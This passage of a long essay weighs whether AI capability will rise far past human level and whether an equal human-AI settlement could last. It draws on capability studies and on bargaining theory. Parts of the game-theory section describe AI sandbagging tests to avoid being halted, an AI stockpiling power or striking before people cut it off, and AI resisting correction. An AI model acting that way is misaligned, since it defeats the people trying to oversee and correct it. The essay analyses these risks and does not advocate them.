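AI research matters more than any of these fields to the claim that AI progress continues past human level, because an AI that was good at AI research could help build its successors. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for use of the model and extra money for computing. The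 researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but reviewers rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested promising ideas on tiny datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Each left more than half of its model budget unspent.

The agents had also asked other AI systems to review drafts. Those reviews never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the problems the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So AI could recognise that the research was weak, but the agents couldn't work out how to improve it.

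This was a small study. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. Kirgis and colleagues also list narrower research tasks with automatic scoring, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, in which agents have beaten human experts. This pattern fits the idea that AI improves fastest where it can check its own results.

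The two rejections show that AI was still below the level of these researchers, but not that progress was slowing as AI approached that level, which a counterexample to the continuation claim would need to show.

Progress in recognising objects in photographs may have slowed around human level. Programs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained person in three years, but in 2024 Tseng and colleagues still described vision models as struggling to surpass humans. This is weak evidence, because it was a passing remark in a paper about Go. Any slowdown could also come from the tests. People decide the correct label for each photograph, so a program that correctly identifies something the labellers missed is marked wrong.

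In some fields, humans can reach the best possible performance. An attentive child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine could do better. Few tasks that matter for power are likely to be like that, but in work such as simple clerical tasks, an AI's advantage might be mostly in speed and price.

### Which fields get counted

Whether these cases support a general conclusion depends on how they were selected. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* started from a prompt by AI Impacts that asked only about skills "where machines have surpassed humans". If AI had passed the best human experts in 20 fields out of 100 and stalled just below them in the other 80, a study that followed this prompt would include only the 20, and AI would appear to go past human level every time.

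AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* covers chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft and the diagnosis of an eye disease. Four of the five are games, where results are easy to check, so AI's success in them is weak evidence of how it will perform in fields such as diplomacy.

Selective reporting has a similar effect within a single field. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned that AI's successes on open problems go viral while its failures rarely get published. Kirgis and colleagues make the same complaint about AI-written research papers, because a developer can submit many and announce only the one a conference accepts.

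Researchers tend to retire a test when AI does well on it and replace it with a harder one, as ARC Prize has done twice. This creates a bias in the other direction, because someone who looks only at the newest tests will usually find AI struggling, however many older tests it has passed.

Chess ratings are the clearest record of what happens after AI passes people. Persuasion and AI research matter more for equality because they bring far more power, but the evidence on them is recent and comes from only a few experiments.

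Choosing the tasks before anyone knows the results removes some of these biases. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that AI's recent solutions to open problems don't amount to a systematic study, so they gave every model the same fixed list of problems and the same budget. A fixed list also shows the failures. At the end of October 2026, neither people nor AI had solved 51 of the problems on it.

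## How much further capability could rise

If AI passes the best human experts, it might stop a little above them or go far beyond, and the further it goes, the harder an equal settlement would be to keep. The speed of progress doesn't show how far it will go. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay written while OpenAI's o1 model was still in preview, compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, which is very fast but still has a long way to travel. It also describes a hypothetical robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing and seems about to win everything else, even though none of these four sports involves an opponent.

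Most graphs of AI progress show how fast capability is rising. Estimating how far it could rise takes other evidence, such as how much capability improves with added computing power, how much computing power people can afford and what physics allows.

### What ten times the computing buys

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts how a language model's errors fall as developers use more computing power. A simple one is

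error = E + a × C^(−b)

The error is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. C is the amount of computing, as a multiple of what a starting model used. E is the error that no amount of computing removes, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The starting model's removable error is a, and b sets how quickly that error shrinks as C grows.

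For illustration, let E be 1.7, a be 1 and b be 0.15.

| Computing | Error | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2.70 | |
| **10** | 2.41 | 0.29 |
| **100** | 2.20 | 0.21 |
| **1,000** | 2.05 | 0.15 |

Each tenfold increase in computing removes 29 per cent of the remaining removable error, so the gains shrink but never stop. Each halving of that error takes about 100 times as much computing.

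A small drop in error can mean a large gain in ability. Suppose a passage of 1,000 words contains one word that depends on solving a hard problem. A model that raises its probability for that word from 1 to 90 per cent has learned to solve the problem, yet its average error falls by only 0.0045. Long tasks also magnify small gains. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

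The opposite can also happen, because a model can lower its error by getting better at guessing punctuation. E exists because no amount of intelligence could reliably predict some parts of text, such as the name a novelist is about to give a character, so it is not a ceiling on ability.

Developers also now supplement prediction with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that scaling laws for this kind of training remain largely unpublished. The best-known scaling laws therefore leave out much of what has recently made models more capable.

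### A steady climb with no human mark

Test scores offer a more direct measure of ability. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from nearly 40 tests into a single score for each model. The scale is arbitrary, since Epoch sets it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150, as Globaia explains. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with other models' scores.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Claude Fable 5 has the highest score in Epoch's data, which run to 1 September 2026, at 162.5. Epoch projects that, if the trend continues, a model setting a new record at the start of 2027 would score between 166 and 176 (90 per cent range).

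Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that the index rises by about 15 points each time computing increases tenfold. That gain has stayed roughly constant over many orders of magnitude of computing. Each further 15 points therefore takes about ten times as much computing as the 15 before.

Developers can also get more capability from the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year. Together, these trends would add 16 to 18 points a year. That is close to the recent pace but more than twice the pace of models without reasoning, so the relationship is only a rough guide.

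The index doesn't mark human level, either for an average person or for the best expert. It also has no maximum score, and a straight-line trend doesn't show where it might end.

### Time horizons

METR bases its measure on human performance. It pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need to complete it, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The model usually works several times faster than people do.

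METR (2026) revised its estimates in January in Time Horizon 1.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. How quickly the horizon doubles depends on where the measurement starts. The last column of the table shows how long it would take at each rate to go from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 16 hours to a working year |
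|---|---|---|---|
| **2019** | 196 days | 3.6 times | 3.7 years |
| **2023** | 131 days | 6.9 times | 2.5 years |
| **2024** | 89 days | 17 times | 1.7 years |

The fastest rate may not last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted soon after the January release that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A company that uses 1 per cent of its training computing for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold while increasing the total by only about half. Once the share reaches half, just doubling the amount increases the total by half.

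Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, so roughly three of the four doublings between it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were in the easier range below 30 minutes, and later doublings were above it.

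METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the tasks behind these figures don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Few of the tasks were long enough, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. The times for the other 26 were estimates.

We also can't locate a ceiling from the data. Growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first, and METR points out that small differences in early data lead to very different estimates of where it stops. For example, suppose two S-shaped curves both start at 1 and nearly double at each step, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. After three steps they reach 7.5 and 8.0, a gap far smaller than METR's uncertainty about a single model.

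In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

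The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even the exponential part is misleading. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend implies. He finds that the horizon at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly inside OpenAI between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR partly agrees, having found that agents score much lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check is used. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat a horizon of 16 hours as two days of an employee's work. It is weaker evidence about the ceiling, because AI could reach the same level on messy work later.

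A long time horizon would not by itself put AI above the best experts. The professionals METR compares models with have about five years' experience on average and start each task without background knowledge of the project. A model that matched them on a 2,000-hour task would be doing a year of competent work, but that wouldn't show it could do something no expert could do in any amount of time.

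### When AI speeds up AI research

The trends could steepen if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and more research produces better algorithms. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues show that even full automation of AI research would not guarantee such an explosion, because improvements may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

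They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. Suppose algorithms become ten times as efficient, needing a tenth of the computing to reach the same capability. By the earlier estimate, this adds about 15 points to Epoch's index. But the next improvements are harder to find. In the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, so after efficiency had risen tenfold, it took ten times the effort to maintain the same rate of progress. The acceleration therefore sustains itself only if 15 extra points multiply research effort by more than ten, which is more than about 15 per cent per point, compounded continuously.

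The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold speedup over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. At this rate, 15 points multiply research effort by 3.7, well short of ten, so AI's help speeds up progress but doesn't keep it accelerating.

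Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But they also expect that the gain per point is rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Newer evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that the loop has strengthened. METR examined the company's data on training, computing and unreleased models from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration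 to the use of AI, but with much uncertainty.

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its report on Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, and 1.7 times in its report on Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher partly because it counted models that Anthropic had not released.

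Epoch's public scores show a similar pattern. Anthropic's best model gained about 8 points in the nine months to November 2025, or 11 a year. It then gained 12.5 points by June 2026, or 23 a year. These dates happen to favor the argument, and some of the gain was catching up, because Anthropic began the later period behind OpenAI and Google. The catching up also helps explain how Anthropic could double its pace while the record across all companies rose at a steady rate.

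In informal polls, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. By the arithmetic above, a twelvefold increase in research effort over 16 points would have been just enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. The latest model also probably scores more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a twelvefold increase spread over more points would not be enough.

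Readers have to take METR's conclusion partly on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR also cautions that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Zvi reads the report as showing that AI might be less than a year from fully automating its own improvement. That extrapolation is much less well supported than the finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up. Staff there told METR's researchers that AI mostly assists people and does little research entirely on its own.

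An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI makes that stage ten times as efficient, training becomes 1.8 times as efficient overall. Even if that stage no longer needed any computing, training would be only twice as efficient, and further gains would have to come from the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of brief acceleration a growth spurt. They also consider it plausible that AI research tools will speed up coding and mathematics while barely improving the broader abilities that matter most in the economy.

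### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Bostrom described the pace of AI progress in terms of optimization power, which is the skilled effort going into improving AI, and recalcitrance, which is how hard AI is to improve. He expected optimization power to surge once AI supplied most of it, and recalcitrance to stay level or fall because developers could always add hardware and data.

Thorstad finds Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance (little resistance to further improvement) either unconvincing or insufficient for an intelligence explosion. Historical evidence supports his view. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress needed ever more researchers. Studies of AI algorithms likewise find that past progress doesn't make further progress easy enough to accelerate by itself. But better AI, unlike better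 wheat, can supply the extra researchers, so the strength of this feedback loop matters a great deal.

In 2022, Thorstad also expected, on empirical grounds, that the rapid growth in AI's capabilities would soon level off. So far it has not, and Epoch AI finds that its capabilities index has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before. That counts against his forecast more than against his main argument, because companies also devoted far more money, chips and people to AI.

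Bales and colleagues raise a different problem for Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that more intelligent designers build proportionally more intelligent systems. We may be able to rank minds by intelligence without being able to say that one is 10 per cent more intelligent than another. Epoch's index, for example, fixes GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, which looks like a 15 per cent advantage. Had Epoch fixed them at 50 and 30 instead, the advantage would be 67 per cent.

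The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues largely avoids this problem. It compares amounts of computing and research effort, which can meaningfully double, and uses the index only to link them. Rescaling the index would not change the result.

Bales and colleagues also give a partial defence of proportionality. They argue that a more intelligent AI might contribute to its successor indirectly, by giving human engineers ideas that take years of trial and error to pay off. The thesis also only has to hold for enough improvements to take AI far beyond human capability. Like Thorstad, though, they want more evidence for the thesis.

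### Money, chips, experiments and physics

If more capability needs exponentially more computing, the cost could limit progress. A training budget of $1 billion that tripled every year would reach $59 trillion after ten years, roughly half of the world's current annual output. Cheaper chips would help, and AI might make the economy grow faster, but no budget can triple every year for long. If computing only doubled each year, that growth would add about 4.5 points a year to Epoch's index, compared with 9 or 10 at the historical rate.

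The next few years look less constrained. In a study for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI extrapolated the computing, power and data needed to continue the trend to 2030 and judged that each bottleneck could probably be overcome. Political opposition may be harder to overcome than engineering problems. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

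Chips limit research as well as training. About 90 per cent of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs. Suppose researchers spend six weeks of a ten-week project thinking and writing code, and the other four waiting for experiments to finish. An AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would still need four weeks, so the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. A million copies of that AI would be no faster unless they found a way to learn as much from fewer or shorter experiments.

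Better algorithms may not make up for a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would soon stop helping if computing power stopped growing.

Data could run short too. Filtering out bad text helps, but it is probably a one-time gain. Much recent progress has come from new practice problems for reinforcement learning, and AI may be able to write more of these itself, most easily for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

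The physical limits on computing are much further away. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A leading AI chip of the early 2020s used 700 watts to do about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. If every operation erased 10,000 bits, chips could in theory become more than 20,000 times as efficient. If each tenfold increase still added 15 points that far out, this alone would raise Epoch's index by about 65 points, compared with the 36-point rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.

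Real chips also lose energy moving signals, so they would fall well short of this bound. But people can build more chips as well as better ones, and better algorithms can get more out of any chip. Physics therefore gives little reason to expect AI to stop near the level of the best human experts. If progress stalls there, the cause is more likely to be money, politics or the difficulty of judging good work. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the review and has little confidence in the conclusion.

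### What forecasters expect

Forecasts vary by decades, partly because people are forecasting different things.

| Who | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published AI researchers** | 2023 | General-purpose AI that outperforms people | Even chance by 2047 |
| **Forecasters on the website Metaculus** | January 2024 | Human-level AI | 2032 |
| **Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic** | Late 2024 | AI that can do anything people can | 2026 or 2027, perhaps with a mild delay |
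| ***METR Time Horizons*** | Early 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | Median of three years |
| **Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic** | May 2026 | AI able to build its own successor | 60 per cent by the end of 2028 |

Amodei and Clark know more than most people about unreleased models, but their company benefits when investors expect rapid progress. The researchers and the Metaculus forecasters answered before reasoning models existed, so their timelines may be outdated.

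Cunningham and colleagues report that experts surveyed in August 2025 gave a median chance of 20 per cent that growth in effective computing, which combines chips and better algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8 per cent. METR's later finding of a doubling at Anthropic makes those estimates look low, although it concerns one company and a different measure.

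Each date in the table is for reaching some level of capability. None of the forecasts estimates how far past it AI would go.

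## Whether equality between humans and AI could last

An AI that was content with an equal share might still seek more in order to protect it. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described a "restless desire of power after power" in all people. He attributed this desire to insecurity as well as greed, since a person may be content with moderate power but unable to secure it "without the acquisition of more".

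Even if an AI had agreed to an equal split and needed no more than half, the same motive could lead it to stockpile chips and power stations while people could still build a rival. People who saw this would have reason to take their own precautions. Hobbes observed that even kings, whose power is greatest, work to secure it. A large enough lead might end this motive, because an AI that nobody could threaten would need no more protection, but then nobody could make it keep the agreement.

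An equal split of wealth can also become unequal without either side taking anything from the other. If each side starts with 100 units, and human wealth grows by 3 per cent a year while the AI's grows by 10, then after 30 years people have 243 units and the AI has 1,745. People are more than twice as rich as before, but their share of the total has fallen from half to about 12 per cent. To stay equal, they would need a claim on what the AI earns, such as shares in its businesses, and the AI would have to keep honouring that claim even once it had the power not to.

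Any settlement would therefore need revising as AI improved, and AI would adapt faster than humans. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI can make changes in days that might take an organisation months, while new laws and habits can take years.

### Promises that a rising party cannot make

War is wasteful, so two rational sides should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why they might fail. They may hide their strength or determination in the hope of better terms, or they may find a settlement that suits them both but be unable to trust each other to keep it. Political scientists call the second of these a commitment problem.

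A party that is growing stronger creates a commitment problem even if it is honest. Suppose the winner of a war would take everything, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of all resources by fighting. If humans and AI are equally likely to win, each can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer an equal split.

Ten years later, the AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning. It can now expect 0.8 from fighting and won't accept less, which leaves people with at most 0.2. If people foresee this and care mainly about the long run, they do better to fight while the odds are even, when they can expect 0.4. Yet both sides would prefer a lasting equal split to a war today. The AI would gain by promising never to ask for more than half, and the promise might be sincere, but people would have no way to enforce it.

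An AI's promise to settle for equality would be easier to believe if an equal share fully satisfied it, but even then it might fight for its own safety if it knew that people were tempted to attack early.

Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism when countries bargain over something that affects their future bargaining power, as they did over Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. Computing power is a good example for AI. An AI that accepts an equal share of the world's chips this year can use those chips to become more capable, and so demand a larger share next year.

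The possibility of a surprise attack makes agreement even harder. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because whoever is shot won't be alive to retaliate.

Suppose an AI would win 80 per cent of the time if it struck before people could cut its power, but people would win 70 per cent of the time if they struck first. If each side would again lose the equivalent of 0.1 of all resources by fighting, the AI would need 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 of all resources to have no reason to attack, and people would need 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. These shares add up to 1.3, so no division of the world's resources would satisfy both sides.

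Hidden strength is a separate obstacle. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Japan knew much more than Russia did about how well the Japanese army could fight. Fearon argues that revealing this might have won Japan better terms, but Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to attack could have ruined the plan.

A highly capable AI may have a reason to hide its ability. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI does better by deliberately performing badly on tests, provided this is easy enough to get away with. This holds whether or not the AI cares about people, so hiding its ability would not be evidence of bad intentions.

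Mohseni also cites the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who argues that both information failures and commitment problems are unusually likely between humans and AI. One answer is to make binding agreements early, while people can still halt the development of more capable AI. An AI that could bind itself would often want to, because people might otherwise stop it. But the agreement has to keep working even if the AI later becomes able to outwit whoever enforces it.

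In Mohseni's example, people can either halt AI development and keep today's terms, or let it continue and bargain again with a stronger AI. He varies that AI's independence and bargaining strength. If the AI doesn't care about people at all, they halt in 65 per cent of cases even though both sides could have gained by continuing. If it gives human welfare a weight of 0.8 out of 1, this rises to 86 per cent, because today's terms are so generous that people have more to lose. The problem disappears only when the weight is close to 1.

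### What would keep people as well off as before AI

Mohseni mainly asks when both humans and AI would gain from their relationship. His standard for humans is that they should be better off than before AI, which is not the same as having an equal share.

Human welfare in his model is 1 − exp(−sx), where x is the human share of all resources and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − exp(−1), or about 0.632. If AI makes their resources ten times as productive, they reach the same welfare with a tenth of the total. Any larger share counts as success, even if the AI has almost nine tenths. If AI only doubled their productivity, people would need half, and the two standards would coincide.

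An AI that does not care about people will leave them resources only if it would lose more than it gained by taking them. This could happen if it depends on human workers, institutions and chip factories. If it would produce 30 per cent less without people, it will accept a human share of up to 30 per cent. It would accept an equal split only if it would lose more than half of its output without people.

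People can also gain leverage by threatening damage. An AI that would lose 30 per cent of its output without human help, and another 25 per cent in a conflict, would accept a human share of up to 55 per cent. But this leverage shrinks as the AI produces more, because destroying 10 units of output takes half of what an AI making 20 units produces and only 1 per cent of what an AI making 1,000 produces.

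Leverage could get people a good agreement with an AI, but it doesn't guarantee one. An AI with a very strong bargaining position would offer people only enough to keep them working, or what they would have if talks failed, whichever was more. Both amounts could be less than people had before AI. If several groups can supply the same labour, the AI can also make them compete until each gets no more than it would without a deal. Control over chips may therefore protect the few people who have it without helping anyone else.

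Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will need people less and people will be less able to harm it. Neither assumption is certain. AI might still need people if new tasks kept appearing that only people could do. But working animals are a discouraging precedent. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

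Once an AI neither needs people nor fears them, they depend on how much it cares about them. Mohseni calls this alignment and represents it by α, the weight the AI gives to human welfare. It gives the remaining 1 − α to its own goal. Let k be the AI's capability, measured by how much of its goal it achieves with each unit of resources. Leaving people a share x then reduces its goal output by kx, and if that share is just enough to make them as well off as before, it provides 0.632 of human welfare. The AI prefers this to taking everything only if

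α × 0.632 > (1 − α) × kx

which rearranges to α > kx/(kx + 0.632). The second column of the table gives this minimum when x is 0.1. The third column uses the same model to find how much alignment the AI would need to leave people half of everything by choice.

| AI capability, k | Least alignment for people to be as well off as before | Alignment needed for the AI to choose equal shares |
|---|---|---|
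| **1** | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| **10** | 0.61 | 0.993 |
| **100** | 0.94 | 0.9993 |
| **1,000** | 0.994 | 0.99993 |

Equal shares require so much more because people with highly productive resources don't need half. With 30 per cent of everything, their welfare is 0.95 out of a possible 1, and another 20 per cent would raise it only to 0.99. An AI that cared about human welfare would see little point in leaving them the extra 20 per cent when it could use that share for its own goal. Kindness is therefore a poor basis for equality in this model. An AI would be more likely to keep to equal shares if it valued equality itself or keeping its word.

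The exact numbers depend on the units for human welfare and the AI's goal, so an alignment of 0.94 has no meaning outside the model. It matters more whether the required alignment approaches 1 as capability rises, and it doesn't have to. If human productivity grew as fast as AI capability, people would need an ever smaller share of resources to stay as well off as before. At k = 100 they would need only a thousandth of all resources, so kx would still be 0.1 and the minimum alignment would still be 0.14. Mohseni doubts that this could continue indefinitely, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce how much they need only up to a point.

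The alignment required also stays bounded if the AI's goal is satiable, so that greater capability doesn't keep making each unit of resources more valuable to it. Mohseni tested 294 combinations of assumptions in which the AI hardly needed people, had a strong bargaining position and could do them great harm. The median alignment required was 0.98 when the value of resources to the AI grew with its capability, and 0.51 when it didn't.

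One well-aligned AI would not be enough to make equality last, because there would be many versions. Suppose versions that keep more resources spread faster. If aligned versions left people half, a version that left them nothing would spread unless its expected penalty was at least half of its resources. Confiscating everything from offenders would work only if people caught at least half of them. If aligned versions left people a tenth, catching a tenth of offenders would be enough, so an equal split requires catching five times as many. The penalty could be that developers retire the selfish version or customers leave it.

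Relying on AIs to police each other adds a tipping point. Suppose the expected penalty for breaking a settlement would be 90 per cent if every AI were an honest monitor, and falls as selfish versions replace honest ones. An equal settlement then collapses once more than 44 per cent of versions are selfish, while one that leaves people a tenth survives until 89 per cent of versions are selfish.

### Property, contracts and the law

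Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose making peace worth more to AIs by giving them the right to own property and make contracts. As Mohseni summarises their argument, these rights would let AIs trade repeatedly with people, to the benefit of both. An AI without these rights can't count on keeping anything it earns, so it has less to lose by rebelling.

Suppose an AI gains 1 unit a year from trading with people and values each year's gain at 90 per cent of the previous year's. Trade is then worth 10 units to it. If breaking the law would let it seize 5 units but end all future trade, it keeps trading. But if people became less useful and the yearly gain fell to 0.3, trade would be worth 3 units and seizing 5 would be better.

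Mohseni objects to relying on such rights because the gains from trading with people shrink to nothing as AI stops needing them. Salib and Goldstein partly agree. They leave the most capable AIs out of their argument, because people might have nothing to offer that such AIs needed. Their proposal is therefore a way to keep peace with AIs roughly as powerful as people, or moderately more so. That could still be very useful if those AIs helped prepare for stronger ones.

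The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful about law. He argues that the most important thing is a law that all parties accept, under which people could live on income from what they own, much as retired people do. Such a law might last longer than trade with humans if AIs also relied on it when dealing with one another, because an AI that seized human property would then weaken the rules that protected its own. But AIs could agree to respect each other's property but not humans'. Human societies have often done this, protecting the property of settlers while taking land from the people who already lived there.

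A law also needs an enforcer. Mohseni argues that if people could no longer enforce it, they would have to rely on another AI, whose attitude to them would matter, or on limits built into the AI subject to the law, which would be a form of alignment.

### Why a stronger AI might hold back

Economists have long studied why powerful rulers don't take everything their subjects have. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies their answers to an AI that wants resources and cares nothing for people. In its example, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc.

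If people can punish theft without losing too much themselves, the AI buys the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move their production to a rival that takes less. Suppose taking everything would bring the AI 10 units this year but only 2 in each later year, because people would leave, while taking a moderate amount would bring 6 every year. The AI would then take the moderate amount if it valued next year's income at least half as much as this year's.

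An AI without rivals faces a similar choice. A patient AI would tax people rather than take everything they have, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce more. If it had some way to bind itself, it might even commit to a fixed tax rate to encourage people to invest, which would ease the commitment problem. Thompson adds that making AIs care only about the short term could backfire, because an AI that ignores next year has no reason to leave people anything. Such an AI may have less reason to seek power, as Carlsmith argues, but it may be more dangerous if it already has power.

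Even an AI that expected to deal with people only once couldn't steal what they hadn't made, so they could produce just enough to live on until it paid in advance for more. Thompson takes this idea from research on how people traded with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. He concludes that the worst outcome would happen only if people could neither punish nor escape the AI and it didn't care about the future.

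Nearly all of this assumes that the AI would do better to get some things from people than to produce them itself. Thompson thinks it would, even if it were better than people at everything, because its computing power would be more valuable on harder problems than on producing zinc. Economists call this comparative advantage. Mohseni replies that people would also have to produce more value than the resources they use up could produce otherwise. If the energy that supports one miner could run a robot that digs three times as much zinc, the AI would do better to replace the miner. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks comparative advantage could preserve well-paid human jobs, but he says that if energy could be turned into computing, it might be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

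Thompson makes a reasonable case that a powerful AI might let people live and work, but his argument gives little reason to expect equality. He accepts that an AI without rivals might enslave people, and says it would give them healthcare and education if this made them more productive. People come closest to equality in his first case, where they can still punish the AI.

A different reason for hope is Barnett's argument, in a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that humans would be no worse off than before if the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything of theirs. But an AI with insatiable goals would have a reason to outbid them for land and energy, which could hurt them without any attack.

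Barnett's argument is stronger if the AI has a limited goal. People who cared only about what they consumed would be easy to satisfy, and Mohseni accepts that such an AI would have little reason to harm them. But if people also wanted the power to correct the AI, the two sides would still be in conflict, because a correction might change the AI's goal. The AI would have to care about people enough to accept that risk, and it would have to care more if their corrections worked better. People could avoid the conflict by giving up that power, but then they would have no protection if the AI changed its mind.

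### Living by a superior's goodwill

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of computers in control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that being kept as pets would be a disaster even if the owner were kind.

Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. On this theory, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to take the other's interests into account, even if it never does interfere. A dog whose owner lets it roam the house is still not free, because the owner could lock the door at any time.

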